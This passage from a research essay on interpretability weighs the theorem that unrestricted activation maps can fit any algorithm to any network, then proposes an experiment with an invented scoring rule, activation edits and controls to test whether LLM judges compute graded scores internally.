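A theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes the problem much worse. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be as complicated as one likes, it can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. Their assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activations that produce each possible output.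 The algorithm must also fit into the network, and the network must give the right answers.

If every input leaves different activations, an unrestricted map can work out from them what the input was, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then does the computing, as a powerful probe does. (This is a stronger relative of Putnam's argument about rocks.)

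The researchers also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task like the one about Mary and John. With complicated maps, they matched an algorithm for the task perfectly even to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. This result goes further than the theorem. With linear maps, the match improved during training, roughly as the model got better at the task. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

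The usual reply is that a map must be simple and must predict new cases. The complicated maps gave a poor match when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Geiger and colleagues, who stress the need to predict new cases, cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. If the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

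The misleading maps in *Parasite Features* were linear, which weakens the first half of this reply. They also worked on new examples of the same kind, so new cases are a strong test only if they differ in ways that would break a false link, such as a change in the vocabulary, the question or the form of the answer.

### An experiment with an invented rule

These problems suggest that a more decisive experiment should use a score that has a known correct value and that the model is very unlikely to have seen people give.

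Researchers could write short stories of equal length that each mention between one and five animals (A), colours (B) and towns (C). The prompt would tell the model to score each story by the rule

score = 2A + B − C

This gives 125 combinations and 17 possible scores, from −2 to 14. The prompt would also contain a table that gives each score an arbitrary word, such as "lamp" for 4 and "river" for 8. The model would have to answer with the word immediately, without writing out any steps. The table would change from one prompt to the next, so the model couldn't do well just by favouring certain numbers or words.

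To find how the model represents the number of animals, the researchers would average its activations for stories with three animals and for stories with one, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They would keep the numbers of colours and towns balanced between the two sets of stories. They would find directions for colours and towns in the same way. They would not train any of these directions to change the answer, since that could create a false link like the one in *Parasite Features*. They would also look for a direction that represents the total.

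A story with one animal, four colours and two towns has a score of 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. The table shows what editing the activations should do if the model computes the rule.

| Edit | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Animals from 1 to 2 | 6 |
| Animals from 1 to 3 | 8 |
| Colours from 4 to 2 | 2 |
| Towns from 2 to 4 | 2 |
| Total replaced with that of a story with two animals, one colour and one town | 4 |
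| Random edit of the same size | 4 |

Raising the internal value of A from 1 to 3 should raise the score by 4 while B and C stay the same. If the model only produces score-like text, we have no reason to expect a proportional change. The edit might do nothing or make the model switch to some other word. If the model had only a vague impression of how much a story contains, adding towns would raise the score instead of lowering it.

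Changing which word stands for each score provides another check. An edit that turns "lamp" into "river" might only make the word "river" more likely. If it instead changes the score to 8, the same edit should produce whichever word stands for 8 in a new table.

### Further conditions

The researchers should find the directions using some of the combinations, perhaps 100 of the 125, and test them on the rest. The test stories should also mention different animals, colours and towns, since the complicated maps failed on new names.

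The edits should carry over to other forms of answer. If the model has to choose the higher-scoring of two stories, our example should lose to a story that scores 6 before we edit A. After the edit, it should beat that story but still lose to one that scores 9. The same edit should also change the model's answer from 1 to 3 when the prompt just asks how many animals there are, which would confirm that the edit does what the researchers think it does.

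Random edits should match the real ones in size, layer and distance from natural activations. If the researchers train a map, they should train a second one in the same way for a false rule, such as 3A + B − C. If edits based on the false rule work equally well, the method is too flexible to support either rule.

If the circuit computes the score, disabling different parts of it should cause specific errors. If the researchers replace the representation of A with its average, 3, the score should become 6 + B − C, so it should still depend on colours and towns. Removing the components that combine the three counts should ruin the scores, but the model should still write fluently, count animals and look up words in a table. Removing random sets of components of the same size should not ruin the scores while leaving those other abilities intact.

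Finally, the researchers should publish their predictions, the layers they will edit, the sizes of the edits and the standard for success before the main test. The standard might be that adding one animal, one colour or one town changes the score by an average of about 2, 1 and −1 respectively. They should also report the result for every story, because analysing only those where the score changed would introduce bias, as it may have done in some judge studies.

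### What the results would mean

If a model named the right word for nearly all the stories as the tables changed, that would be strong evidence, even without any edits to activations, against the view that it only produces score-like text for this task. A defender of that view could still say that the model has no overall score inside it, only separate influences on each word. Success with the edits to A, B and C, the replaced totals and the choices between stories would be evidence against that reply too.

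Heuristic scoring would lose support if the words depended on something irrelevant, such as how often a story mentions the same animal, or if an edit changed the model's count of animals to 3 but left the score at 4. The second result would suggest that the score does not use this count, though the model might have another copy of the count elsewhere. Finding no direction that works would be weaker evidence, because the representation might not be linear. If the model could not follow the rule in one pass even without edits, the researchers would have to try an easier rule.

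In the mixed case, the model would often name the wrong word, but the total would be right and edits to A would still have the correct effect on its choices between stories.

Success with the invented rule would not settle how the same model rates essays. The prompt states that rule, but nobody gives a judge a formula for coherence. A model that can calculate a score from a stated rule may still give every essay much the same score. The invented rule also uses features that anyone can count, whereas researchers don't know which features a judge uses for essays or how much weight it gives them. Failure would not settle the question either, because a model might have learned to assess essays in training and still fail to apply an unfamiliar rule.

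To run this test on essays, researchers would first have to estimate the judge's rule. They could independently vary the sentence order, factual accuracy and length of some essays, and use the judge's ratings to estimate how much weight it gives each feature. They could then predict how editing the corresponding activations would change its ratings of other essays. The predictions would be less exact than with an invented rule, but they would be about ratings that people use.

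The full experiment requires access to a model's activations, so most researchers could run it only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all the internal evidence about scores comes from such models. *Opening LLM Judges* covers 64 of them, from 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Feldhus and colleagues' five judges are also open-weight. Anthropic's study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, since its researchers could examine their own company's model. On closed models, outside researchers can run only the parts of the experiment that need just the model's answers, such as the changing tables and the choices between stories. Those parts can show whether a model follows the rule, but not whether a graded total inside it produces the answer.
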